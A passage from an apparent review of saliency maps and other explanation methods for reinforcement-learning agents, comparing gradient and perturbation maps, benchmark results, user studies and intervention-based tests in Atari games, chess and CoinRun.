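The two-pixel agent from the previous section illustrates the difference. Its state value is V = 2x₁, where x₁ measures how clear the road is, and a positive x₂ means a car is on the right. Suppose x₂ equals x₁ on every screen in the game. With λ = 1, direct optimisation gives the image (1, 0). This image correctly leaves out the car, which has no effect on V, but it never occurs in the game. A generator that has learned the pattern can produce only images of the form (z, z), and maximising V with a penalty of z² gives (1, 1). This screen can occur, but it includes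 the car even though the car has no effect on V. The gradient map of (1, 1) is (2, 0), which marks only the road.

It therefore makes sense to combine the two methods, either by computing a saliency map of the generated screen or by changing one object in it and rerunning the network. In Seaquest, for example, one could refill the oxygen meter and see whether the action values change.

### Newer generators and checks in the environment

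Later work on explaining agents has mostly looked for counterfactual states, which are similar to the current state but would make the agent act differently. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) generated such states for Atari agents, and they helped people without machine learning training identify a flawed agent. The states could still be unrealistic. Saulières reproduces one in which the agent supposedly moves Ms. Pac-Man left, although she is missing from the screen. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have applied counterfactual methods for agents only to simple settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

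*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) uses a world model, a network that predicts how the environment changes after an action. A second model, trained in reverse, generates the earlier state from which a desired action would have led to a desired result. In a study with 70 people, participants who saw these states identified the cause of an agent's failure in 65% of cases, compared with 27% for those who did not. But Singh and colleagues did not test whether the agent would take the desired action in the generated states. The reverse model learns which states came before an action in the training data, and its training does not require the final policy to choose that action there.

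Robotics researchers have checked generated scenes more directly. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Google DeepMind team edited photographs of a robot's workspace and used a diffusion video model to predict what the robot would do. In one generated video, the robot touched a person's hand while reaching for a block, and in another it closed a laptop with scissors on it. The team rebuilt these scenes with real props and observed the same unsafe behaviour. However, the robot's policies had learned from human demonstrations instead of rewards, and the team proposed and filtered scenes instead of optimising an output of the policy.

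*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the original idea. It tests agents trained by reinforcement learning to park a car, drive, and control a humanoid body, and it searches over starting conditions, such as the layout of a car park, instead of pixels. A world model predicts how each episode would unfold and estimates whether the agent would fail, and the simulator then runs the most promising candidates. With the same number of simulator runs, the best versions of the method found 22% to 79% more new failures than the strongest earlier method, depending on the task. A simulator can load a car park layout directly, but an Atari emulator can't continue from a generated picture because it needs the contents of the game's memory.

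These checks are still needed because optimisation can exploit a world model just as it can a classifier. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) examined planners that search for the actions with the best predicted outcome in a learned model. Sometimes a planner found a plan that worked and then replaced it with one that failed. In all 82 cases where the two could be compared, the model had rated the failing plan as better.

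World models can also be wrong about failures without any such search. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven world models with conventional simulators and a real robot. On one set of simulated tasks, the models were off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average when estimating how often a policy would fail through bad planning or bad execution. When a small change to the scene made a policy much less successful, the models understated the drop in success 95% of the time.

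## Are maps made by altering the image better than gradient maps for agents?

Gradient ascent tends to produce screens that the game can't show, and gradient maps have a related problem. The gradient points towards a pattern of tiny brightness changes, usually one that no movement of a ball or a car would produce. According to *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, this is why gradient maps of agents are hard to interpret. The paper's alternative is a perturbation map, which is made by altering the screen in a way that makes sense to a person, running the network again and measuring how much its outputs change.

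### Blurring one patch at a time

In Pong, a blur around the ball spreads out the ball's pixels, so the frame no longer shows exactly where the ball is. If the agent's outputs then change a lot, they depended on that information. For a position (i, j) in the current frame I, the method works as follows:

1. Blur the whole frame with a Gaussian filter that has a standard deviation of 3 pixels. The result is a second image, A.
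2. Make a mask M of numbers between 0 and 1 that is largest at (i, j) and fades out around it, with a standard deviation of 5 pixels.
3. Mix the two images pixel by pixel, I′ = (1 − M)I + MA, so that the blur affects only the area around (i, j).
4. Run the network on I′ and compare its outputs with those for I.

The score for the state value is half the squared change,

S_V = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))²,

and the score for the policy adds up the squared changes in all the logits,

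S_π = ½ Σ_a (z_a(I) − z_a(I′))².

The researchers used logits instead of probabilities because they gave sharper maps.

The blur map is more closely related to the gradient than it may seem. Let δ = I′ − I be the change that the blur makes to the frame. If δ is small, the first-order Taylor expansion gives

V(I′) − V(I) ≈ ∇V · δ, so S_V ≈ ½ (∇V · δ)².

The product ∇V · δ is the directional derivative of V along δ, multiplied by the length of δ. The blur map therefore uses the same derivatives as the gradient map, but it weights each one by how much the blur changes the corresponding pixel, then sums the results before squaring.

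This has two useful effects. First, a pixel that the blur leaves unchanged contributes nothing. For example, a corner pixel that is always black in the game can have a large derivative, which makes it bright in a gradient map, but it can't appear in the blur map if its surroundings are black too. Second, speckle partly cancels out. If two neighbouring pixels have derivatives of 5 and −5 and the blur brightens both by 0.1, their contributions add up to zero.

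The researchers hypothesise that their maps are easier to interpret because the blur is a visually meaningful change. That is plausible, but averaging over neighbouring pixels probably helps too. The approximation could be used to test this, though the paper does not do so. One backward pass gives ∇V, which can be multiplied by each δ to estimate S_V at every position. If the resulting map were as clear as the blur map, there would be little need to run the network on the blurred frames.

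A blurred ball never appears in the game either, so blurring reduces the original problem without removing it. Blurring also misses areas of even brightness, because it doesn't change them. Their score is zero even if the agent depends on them being empty.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. The agents receive frames of 80 × 80 pixels, and the method samples every fifth pixel in both directions. This gives 16 × 16 = 256 positions, so one map takes 256 forward passes in addition to the one for the original frame. A gradient map of V takes a single backward pass, which requires about as much computation as two or three forward passes, so the blur map of V takes around 100 times as much. The difference is smaller for the policy, because the same 256 passes also give the changes in all the logits, while gradients require a backward pass for each logit.

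### Agents that cheat in a known way

The researchers used videos of these maps to describe the strategies of several agents. For example, shortly before a Pong agent played a shot that its opponent couldn't return, the map marked the agent's own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent was exploiting the predictable opponent with a fixed series of moves. Because nobody knows the correct explanation in such a case, they also built agents for which they knew it.

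The researchers added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. For one group of agents, these pixels encoded the action that a strong expert agent considered most probable, and for a control group they had random values. Both groups learned to imitate the expert. After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above human baselines, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. But the blur maps differed clearly, highlighting the hint pixels for the agents that had received real hints and features of the game for the control agents.

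Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) point out in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that the researchers verified their saliency maps only in this case, where they had inserted the decisive feature themselves. The case is also easy because the hints are separate from the rest of the game and directly give away the answer. The researchers did not test gradient maps, which would probably have marked the hints too. The experiment therefore shows that blur maps can expose this kind of cheating, but not that they do so better than gradient maps.

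Maier and colleagues want harder tests with known answers. They rebuilt the Atari 2600 console in software so that approximate derivatives can be computed through it, and reproduced the memory and screens of 64 games exactly. Researchers could check an explanation against the console's known workings. So far, Maier and colleagues have demonstrated this only for the path from the joystick to the screen, not for a trained agent.

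A survey of 31 students also used the hint-pixel agents. The students watched videos of a hint agent and a control agent playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. Each time they judged which agent had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Hint agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

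The number of students who correctly chose the control agent rose from 11 to 18 after they saw the maps. No group watched the plain videos twice, so a second viewing could explain part of the change. But students who switched generally mentioned the "green dots" that the hint agent depended on, so the maps probably made the difference. When asked what the hint agent mainly used to make its decisions, 67.7% of students named the ball before they saw the maps, and the same share named the hint pixels afterwards.

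### Gradients as a debugging tool

Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) defended gradient methods in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* They trained four kinds of agent, two based on DQN and two on A3C, and tested several gradient methods in Breakout and Seaquest. They agreed with the critics about plain gradients, whose maps mixed a lot of noise with the important features for every agent, and considered these maps very poorly suited to debugging. Guided backpropagation gave the best results and was the most stable, with highlights in most frames of a video rather than only every fourth or fifth.

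Their best example is a bug in one of their own agents, which had separate value and advantage streams. The agent scored more than 3000 points in Seaquest, about as much as a comparable network, so the bug was not apparent from its score. When they applied guided backpropagation to each stream, the gradients of the value stream were strong but chaotic, and only the advantage stream seemed to have learned anything. They then found that a layer in the value stream was wrongly connected and that the stream was merged incorrectly with the advantage stream. The best agent in the study, which had the same design, reached 9521 points.

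However, guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues replaced a classifier's weights with random numbers. Rosynski and colleagues argue that this criticism does not seem to apply to agents, because the maps looked different for well-trained and badly trained agents. They did not repeat the test with random weights, so their evidence is indirect.

The bug is still evidence that the maps contained some information about the weights. The two streams share their convolutional layers, so a method that only redrew the screen should have given similar maps for both. The maps differed enough to raise suspicion, and the researchers could then confirm the errors in the code. Someone who concludes that the agent has learned to watch out for fish because a fish is bright on the map has no such confirmation. Early convolutional layers that respond to small shapes could make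 the fish bright, whatever the later layers do with it.

Some bugs can also be found without a map. In another agent, Rosynski and colleagues found that the gradients from the output to the input were all zero, which they could also see by printing the numbers. They then examined one layer at a time and found that only the first three had started to learn. Perturbation maps are less suited to this kind of search because they normally measure only the network's final outputs.

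Grad-CAM is another alternative that takes little computation, and it can produce a separate map for each action. Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata, in *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, applied it to the action logits of A3C agents. In Pong, the maps of a less trained agent followed the ball, while a fully trained agent seemed to repeat one winning shot, mostly without reacting to the ball. In the shooting game BeamRider, the map marked the agent's remaining torpedoes even when the agent chose an action that didn't fire one.

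The torpedoes suggest that the maps are less specific to the action than they are meant to be. Rosynski and colleagues expected Grad-CAM to emphasise the particular fish that the agent was avoiding or targeting, but found no sign of this. They also found that Grad-CAM failed to show the oxygen bar in Seaquest, although guided backpropagation did. Weitkamp and colleagues studied a Seaquest agent that died because it never surfaced for oxygen. Its Grad-CAM maps were not bright on the oxygen bar, which suggested that the agent had not learned to surface. The agent's deaths support this conclusion, but the dark oxygen bar adds little evidence, because Grad-CAM may have missed it.

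### From patches to objects

A blurred patch can contain half a ghost and a piece of wall. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* describes maps of whole objects instead. A program finds the objects on the screen by comparing it with stored pictures of them. It then covers one object at a time with the background colour and computes

w = Q(s,a) − Q(s_o,a),

where s_o is the screen without object o. A positive w means that the object raises the estimated value of the action, and a negative w means that it lowers it. Unlike the blur map and the 2013 gradient map, this keeps the sign, so it can distinguish a pellet from a ghost. A screen with ten objects requires only 11 forward passes, but somebody has to provide the pictures, and the program can't mark anything that isn't on its list.

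Removing an object is often a sensible change to the game, but the resulting value may still have little to do with the agent's choice. For example, the two-pixel agent from the section on agents has the estimates Q(left) = 2x₁ + x₂ and Q(right) = 2x₁ − x₂, where x₁ measures how clear the road is and x₂ is positive when there is a car on the right. At the screen (1, 0.5), the estimates are 2.5 and 1.5, so the agent steers left. Only x₂ affects this choice. The table shows what several measures give when x₁ or x₂ is set to zero, along with two gradient maps.

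| Measure | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Half the sum of squared changes (as in the blur method) | 4 | 0.25 |
| Change in Q(left) (as in object maps) | 2 | 0.5 |
| Gradient map of Q(left) | 2 | 1 |
| SARFA | 0 | 0.38 |
| Gradient map of Q(left) − Q(right) | 0 | 2 |

The first three measures make the clear road look more important than the car, while the last two correctly give the clear road a value of zero. Each group contains both perturbation and gradient methods. For this agent, choosing the right output to measure matters more than choosing between perturbation and gradients.

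Puri, Verma and colleagues introduced SARFA in *Explain Your Move* (2019). Their main example is a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's queen and rook. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it changes the values of all the moves, so the blur and object measures both mark it as important.

SARFA first applies a softmax to the action values, which gives each action a share P(s,a). For the chosen action a and an altered state s′, it computes

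Δp = P(s,a) − P(s′,a).

If removing a piece lowers all the values by the same amount, the shares stay the same and Δp is zero. The second part of the method deals with changes that mainly affect other actions. In the chess position, removing a certain black pawn makes a different bishop move more attractive without affecting the value of the move that Stockfish played. SARFA therefore computes the shares of the remaining actions without the chosen one, before and after the change. It measures the difference between them with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It then combines both parts as

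K = 1/(1 + D), S = 2KΔp/(K + Δp).

This is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, which is small when either is small. The two-pixel example has only one remaining action, so K is 1. K also has little effect when all the action values in a game are almost equal, because the shares of the remaining actions then stay close to equal whatever changes.

Puri and colleagues had three strong players mark the pieces that mattered for the correct move in 100 chess puzzles, and SARFA's maps matched their choices better than the two earlier methods' maps did. This is only indirect evidence of faithfulness, because Stockfish might choose a move for reasons other than the players'. Perturbation also has the practical advantage of not needing a gradient. A gradient map wasn't an option here, because Stockfish searches through possible moves and has no usable gradient from the board to its choice.

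However, the method only removes things, so it can't show that an empty square is important. It also treats each piece separately, even when two pieces matter only together. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that some changes produce impossible states, such as a Pong screen without a paddle, so a version of the objection to gradients also applies to perturbation maps.

### What happens when the methods are measured

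Huber, Limmer and André (2022) compared five perturbation methods in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, using DQN agents for four games. Besides the blur method and SARFA, they tested three methods from image classification:

- Occlusion covers one patch at a time with a single colour and records the change in the chosen action's value.
- RISE covers random parts of the image thousands of times and averages the results.
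- LIME divides the image into segments, removes random combinations of them, and fits a linear model to the outputs.

They first replaced the agents' weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer. Most of the maps changed considerably, but the blur method's maps depended little on the output layer, which has the most direct influence on the agent's choice. To find the cause, they changed one part of the method at a time. Using black circles instead of blurred ones made almost no difference. Measuring only the chosen action's value instead of all the outputs largely solved the problem.

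A short calculation supports their explanation. Suppose a blur changes the activations of the last hidden layer by Δh, and the output layer has n actions with independent random weights of mean 0 and variance σ². The sum of the squared changes in the outputs is then nσ²‖Δh‖² on average. This sum depends on how much the hidden layer changed, but hardly on the particular weights. A single output depends much more on the weights, because one change in the hidden layer can alter it strongly while another of the same size doesn't alter it at all.

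Huber and colleagues then ran the insertion test, which starts with a covered screen and uncovers the most salient pixels first, so a higher score means a better map. They separately measured the chosen action's value and its advantage over the average action, and covered the screen with either black or random pixels. The table shows averages over 1000 states of Ms. Pac-Man.

| Map | Value, black | Advantage, black | Value, random pixels | Advantage, random pixels |
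|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion with grey | 0.32 | −0.13 | 2.98 | 0.44 |
| SARFA with black | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| SARFA with blur | 0.62 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Blur method | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.10 | −0.01 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

Occlusion was best for the value and SARFA for the advantage, but only when the colour or blur in the method suited the test. Occlusion with black had the best value score on black screens, but did worse than a random map on screens of random pixels. Occlusion with grey did the reverse. The results varied a lot between states, and LIME did best on most measures in Breakout, so no method was best overall. The maps also showed the difference between value and advantage. In Ms. Pac-Man, the other methods often marked the displayed score, which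 helps to predict future reward, but Huber and colleagues found no such marking in the SARFA maps they looked at.

Their study did not include gradient maps. Helmboldt (2022) did include them in a master's thesis, *Evaluating Saliency Map Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, which tested two DQN agents on Breakout, a weaker one with an average score of 38 and a stronger one with 380. At every step of a game, Helmboldt computed a map, deleted the most salient pixels and let the agent act on what was left. The table shows the percentage of pixels he had to delete before the agent's reward first fell to 5% of its normal level. A lower percentage is better. He deleted at most 10% of the pixels.

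| Method | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Plain gradients | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| RISE | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| LIME, better of two versions | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Grad-CAM | Not reached | 2.7% |
| SmoothGrad | Not reached | Not reached |

Plain gradients did about as well as RISE, the best perturbation method in the test. For the stronger agent, the difference was about seven pixels in a frame of 84 × 84. The gradient methods were also about 30 times faster, fast enough to produce maps while the game was running. The thesis did not test the blur method or SARFA.

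This test usefully measures how the agent actually plays, but it is small. Helmboldt ran one game for each setting, and the weaker agent's results fluctuated strongly. Layer-wise relevance propagation did best largely because its maps led to the ball being deleted. A program that always marked the ball would probably do well too, even though it would contain no information about the agent.

SmoothGrad's failure fits the original objection to gradients. Its maps marked the empty area below the bricks. Helmboldt suspects that the added noise filled this area with colours that never appear there in the game, and that the agent reacted to them.

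The gradient methods mostly marked the ball, the paddle and the lower bricks, while the perturbation methods marked bricks further up. Deleting those higher bricks ruined the agent's play even though the ball and the paddle were still visible. Helmboldt concluded that the agent used the bricks as reference points and recommended using one method from each family. But the agent may instead have played badly because the deletion left a hole in the wall unlike any it had encountered in training. Filling the hole in several different ways would help to test which explanation is right.

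Beylier and colleagues mainly use layer-wise relevance propagation, because its maps are sharper than gradient maps and take less computation than perturbation maps. They then repeat their key results with plain gradients, SmoothGrad and a perturbation method. They add up the saliency of all the pixels in an object and average over many frames, which reduces the effect of noise in individual pixels.

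The next table lists the methods with the best evidence on each criterion.

| Criterion | Best method | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Plain gradients | Noisy maps |
| No access to the network's weights | Perturbation methods | Results depend on the type of change |
| Finding faults inside a network | Guided backpropagation | May partly redraw the screen |
| Finding pixels the agent needs in order to play | Layer-wise relevance propagation | One game, two agents |
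| Explaining the estimated value | Occlusion | The colour has to suit the test |
| Explaining the choice of action | SARFA | No comparison with the gradient of a difference |

### Do the maps help people?

Besides the survey with hint pixels, three studies tested perturbation maps on people. None of them included gradient maps, so they can show whether perturbation maps are useful, but not whether they are more useful than gradient maps.

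In a test of object maps, 40 people predicted Ms. Pac-Man's next move, half from screenshots and half from object maps of the same moments. The screenshot group was right 56.5% of the time and the map group 58.0%, which is not a significant difference. The maps did help in some situations. In one, 75% of the screenshot group expected Ms. Pac-Man to go left for a cherry, while 60% of the map group correctly predicted that she would continue down towards some pellets. In another situation, the screenshot group did better. Overall, the map group did about as well as the screenshot group even though the maps didn't show the walls or what the objects were.

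Puri and colleagues gave 40 chess players 15 puzzles, some with a saliency map of Stockfish's move and some without.

| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 77.5 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.4% | 67.0 seconds |
| Blur method's measure | 40.8% | 71.0 seconds |
| Object map's measure | 24.6% | 102.3 seconds |

Players did better with SARFA maps than with no map, but worse with the other two kinds. The paper's text describes the object measure as slightly better than no map, which contradicts these figures. A map that marks the wrong pieces can evidently do harm. However, the study measures how well a map hints at the correct move, and a map can do that without accurately showing how Stockfish found the move.

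In the largest study, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), 124 people without training in AI watched an agent play a simple strategy game. One group saw only the game. A second also saw perturbation maps, a third saw bars with the agent's predictions for different types of reward, and a fourth saw both. At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored their answers.

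Only the group that saw both maps and reward bars did significantly better than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). Across all the groups, people who saw maps did somewhat better than those who didn't, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.086). The reward bars had a clearer effect (p = 0.012). The two explanations also helped people notice different things. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen the maps. All eight who noticed that it avoided harming its allies to an unreasonable degree had seen the bars.

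Better descriptions did not reliably lead to better predictions. At three of the 14 decision points, the group with both explanations predicted the agent's action least accurately and the group with neither did best. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to information overload, and some participants complained that the maps and bars were confusing.

*Why the Agent Made that Decision*, a newer study, asked people whether saliency maps for Super Mario Bros., Enduro and Seaquest matched their own understanding and seemed reasonable. Their answers measure how convincing a map is. If an agent plays Enduro by watching the mountains on the horizon, people would probably rate a faithful map lower than one that marks the nearest car.

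## Can a saliency map show why an agent acted?

A saliency map can suggest why an agent acted, but testing that suggestion takes an experiment. The map only marks parts of one screen, which isn't enough to establish an explanation such as "the agent is aiming at the tunnel". In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen counted how often researchers had tested such explanations, then tested three of their own. Saulières, whose survey lists 32 works on saliency maps for agents, refers readers to their paper for a detailed analysis.

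### Forty-six claims and three experiments

Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers that cited one of four kinds of saliency map: gradient maps, perturbation maps, object maps, and maps from networks with built-in attention layers. Eleven of the papers used such maps as evidence about an agent, in 46 separate claims. Every claim equated the bright areas with the agent's focus, and 40 also offered an explanation of its behaviour. Only three claims came with further experiments.

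| Kind of map | Claims | Explain behaviour | Tested further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Perturbation | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Object | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention layer | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

Annasamy and Sycara ran two of the three experiments. Their maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they put an extra pellet next to its usual route, and the agent did not eat it. They also inverted a triangular formation of ships in Space Invaders. The agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear the ships. In the third experiment, Rupprecht and colleagues watched their Seaquest agent run out of oxygen. The survey lists this experiment under perturbation maps, although the original claim came from generated screens.

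The zero for gradient maps is weaker evidence about the whole field than it looks, because 17 of the 21 claims come from a single paper, *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents* (2018). That paper claims, for example, that an Enduro agent recognises dawn from the colours of the sky and the mountains and prepares for the next race. The other four claims are by Wang, Zahavy, Bogdanovic and their colleagues, about the early maps of game-playing networks. Still, the claim about dawn would have been easy to test, for example by giving the sky its dawn colours at another time of day.

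Atrey and colleagues also object that some of the claims can't be refuted. They cite Zahavy and colleagues' remark that the Seaquest agent mistook a diver for an enemy, because it is unclear what observation would count against it. But one could test the remark, since an agent that confuses the two should shoot at a lone diver about as often as at a lone enemy.

### Changing the game instead of the pixels

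To make claims testable, Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed form:

{concepts X} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}.

For the tunnel in Breakout, X is the bricks, R is the ability to recognise a partly finished tunnel, and B is moving the paddle so that the ball flies towards the tunnel. Each of these parts of the claim can be false.

The next step is to test the claim by changing something and seeing whether it still holds. A game program keeps a state, such as the positions of the ball and the bricks, and draws the screen from it. Saliency methods alter only the screen, whereas Atrey and colleagues changed the state and let the game draw the new screen. They used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set all of the state variables.

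They distinguish three kinds of change:

| Kind | Pixels | Game state | Concept under study | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Same | Same | Adding faint noise |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Same | Mirroring the scene |
| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Changes | Moving the player's character elsewhere |

In causal modelling, a "fat-hand" intervention accidentally alters other relevant things. Whether a change is fat-hand depends on the concept being tested. For example, shifting the wall sideways in Breakout preserves the concept "there is a tunnel" but not "the tunnel is directly above the paddle".

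Atrey and colleagues argue that if a bright tunnel in a saliency map means that the agent has learned what a tunnel is, then a tunnel in another place should be bright as well. They tested agents trained with A2C, an actor-critic method, keeping the network's weights fixed and computing gradient, perturbation and object maps for the same altered states.

### A tunnel in another place

Shifting the bricks left weakened the saliency on the tunnel, and shifting them right strengthened it. Because the paddle was on the right, they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern did not return. It did not appear when they mirrored the bricks either. They concluded that the saliency depended on the tunnel's location, not just its presence.

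This counts against the agent having a general concept of a tunnel, but it does not show that the original map was wrong. An agent that usually digs in the same place may never have learned to deal with tunnels elsewhere, and its fully connected layers have separate weights for each position. A faithful map of such an agent should change when the tunnel moves. The test also leaves the last part of the claim untested, because it measured the saliency on the moved tunnel and not whether the agent still sent the ball there.

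### A false score

In Amidar, the player has to travel along every passage of a maze-like board while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as bright on the maps as the player's own character. Since the game is deterministic, the agent might have learned which action goes with which score, and so use the score as a guide around the board. Atrey and colleagues changed the display in four ways:

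- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They fixed it at one number for the whole game.
- They started it at 3000 and made it count down.

All four changes reduced the agent's reward, though by different amounts, usually because the agent died early. The saliency on the score hardly changed. The researchers calculated the correlation between the differences in reward and the differences in saliency, both measured against the unaltered game. The table gives the results for three of the changes.

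| Displayed score | Gradient maps | Object maps | Perturbation maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.28 | 0.14 | −0.02 |
| Fixed | 0.29 | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| Counting down | 0.26 | 0.12 | −0.09 |

Gradient maps have the highest correlations, but a correlation of 0.29 means that one difference accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the other. Even this may be partly an artefact, because when an agent died early, the researchers carried its last reward forward and set the saliency to zero, which increased both differences. The very small p-values in the appendix (around 10⁻¹⁹ for gradient maps) are also misleading, because they match a calculation that treats 1000 consecutive time steps as independent. For the object maps, the main text reports only one of the four correlations as significant, but the appendix shows three.

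Atrey and colleagues correctly conclude that saliency does not determine behaviour, since nobody could have predicted from these maps how much reward the agent would lose. But there is little reason to expect saliency and reward to change together. Suppose the logit for "left" contains the term 3x, where x is the brightness of a pixel in the score display. The term's derivative is 3 whichever digits appear. If a false digit raises x by 0.5, the logit rises by 1.5 and the agent may turn the wrong way, but the gradient map stays the same.

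If an agent relies on the score, a faithful saliency map should therefore keep the score bright even when false digits ruin the agent's play. The experiment confirms that the score display influences what the agent does, but not how, or whether "a guide around the board" is a good description.

### Enemies nearby

Atrey and colleagues had the impression that enemies close to the player were brighter on the maps. This would suggest that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and so avoid them. They checked this on 1000 frames of ordinary play, then moved the salient enemies closer to the player or further away. The table shows the correlation between an enemy's distance from the player and its saliency. A negative number means that nearer enemies were brighter.

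| Enemy | Gradient, ordinary play | Gradient, moved | Perturbation, ordinary play | Perturbation, moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.06 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| 2 | −0.15 | 0 | −0.19 | 0.13 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| 4 | −0.09 | 0 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| 5 | −0.08 | 0 | −0.22 | 0.03 |

The paper reports no correlation for either method, but all ten correlation coefficients in ordinary play are negative, so the impression was apparently right, if exaggerated. For perturbation maps, the pattern mostly disappears when the researchers move the enemies. Something else that tends to accompany a nearby enemy, such as the part of the board the player is in, may have caused it. The p-values suggest that the researchers tested only about 100 moved positions for most enemies, so distance may still have a weak effect.

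For gradient maps, the appendix gives a slope of 0, a correlation of 0 and a p-value of 0 for every moved enemy. Atrey and colleagues take this as a sign that distance has no effect on the saliency. However, real measurements almost never give a correlation of exactly zero five times in a row, and a correlation of zero has a p-value of 1, not 0. The formula for the correlation between distance d and saliency s suggests what happened:

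r = cov(d, s) / (σ_d σ_s),

where cov is the covariance and σ is the standard deviation. If the saliency is the same at every distance, the slope is zero, but the correlation is 0/0 and has no value. A program may still print a zero in its place.

Saliency could be constant for several reasons. The gradient may have been zero on all the moved enemies, although it was not zero in ordinary play. Small values may have disappeared when a program rounded the map to whole brightness levels. The program may also have measured the wrong area or reused the map of the original frame. The saliency values themselves would show which explanation is correct. The column of zeros most likely means that the measurement failed, and it is not by itself evidence that distance does not affect gradient maps.

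### Faithful maps and wrong explanations

The three cases show that people read too much into maps. They took a bright tunnel as evidence that the agent had a concept of tunnels, or treated a loose impression about enemies as a rule. None of the cases shows that a map misrepresented what the network's output depended on. We also can't use them to estimate how many of the 46 published claims are false, because the researchers came up with the hypotheses themselves after watching their own agents. Their conclusion that maps are useful for exploring but not for explaining holds even if every map is faithful.

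*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* inferred from perturbation maps that a Pong agent was overfitted to its predictable opponent, an explanation the survey lists as untested. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) later found that other Pong agents depended on their opponent in this way. The maps of these agents looked sensible, marking the ball and both paddles. But when the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible while it went on playing, the agents did no better than random ones.

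In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball with a small delay, so their vertical positions have a correlation above 99%. An agent can therefore position its own paddle by following the opponent instead of the ball. Delfosse and colleagues discovered this with a different kind of agent, which bases its decisions on named quantities such as the distance between two objects. Its decision tree used the vertical distance between the paddles and largely ignored the ball. After they retrained this agent with the opponent removed from its inputs, it could play with or without a visible opponent.

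Making the opponent invisible also makes the screen unfamiliar, which could harm an agent for other reasons, so Delfosse and colleagues included a version in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. They regard the results as a serious challenge to the faithfulness of the maps. Yet the maps did mark the opponent, and the agents did depend on it. The maps could not show that the agents needed the opponent in order to track where the ball was going. A reader who expects a Pong player to watch everything that moves has no reason to be suspicious of such a map.

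### Editing the network

One way to test an explanation is to predict what will go wrong when the feature it mentions is removed from the network. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, did this with an agent for CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach a coin at the end of the level. The game generates every level at random. The agent, trained with the actor-critic method PPO, saw one 64 × 64 pixel colour image at a time. It was rewarded only for reaching the coin, so the state value is roughly the probability of completing the level.

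They used integrated gradients, but divided the state value among the activations of the third convolutional layer instead of the pixels, with a baseline of zero for every activation. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation to group the layer's channels into a few features. To see what a feature detected, they looked at the patches of real frames that activated it most. Some features responded to buzzsaws, others to coins or to enemies moving left.

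These features helped explain some odd value estimates. At one moment the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% because the coin feature responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background. At another it dropped from 94% to 85% because the buzzsaw feature responded to the agent's crouching figure.

The researchers then tested the features by editing the weights. For a feature with direction v in the layer's activations, they multiplied the next layer's kernel by

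P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²,

which removes everything along v before the next layer can use it. If the buzzsaw feature really detects buzzsaws, the edited agent should run into buzzsaws and otherwise play as before. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels that each agent failed, by cause.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
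| Without buzzsaw feature | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
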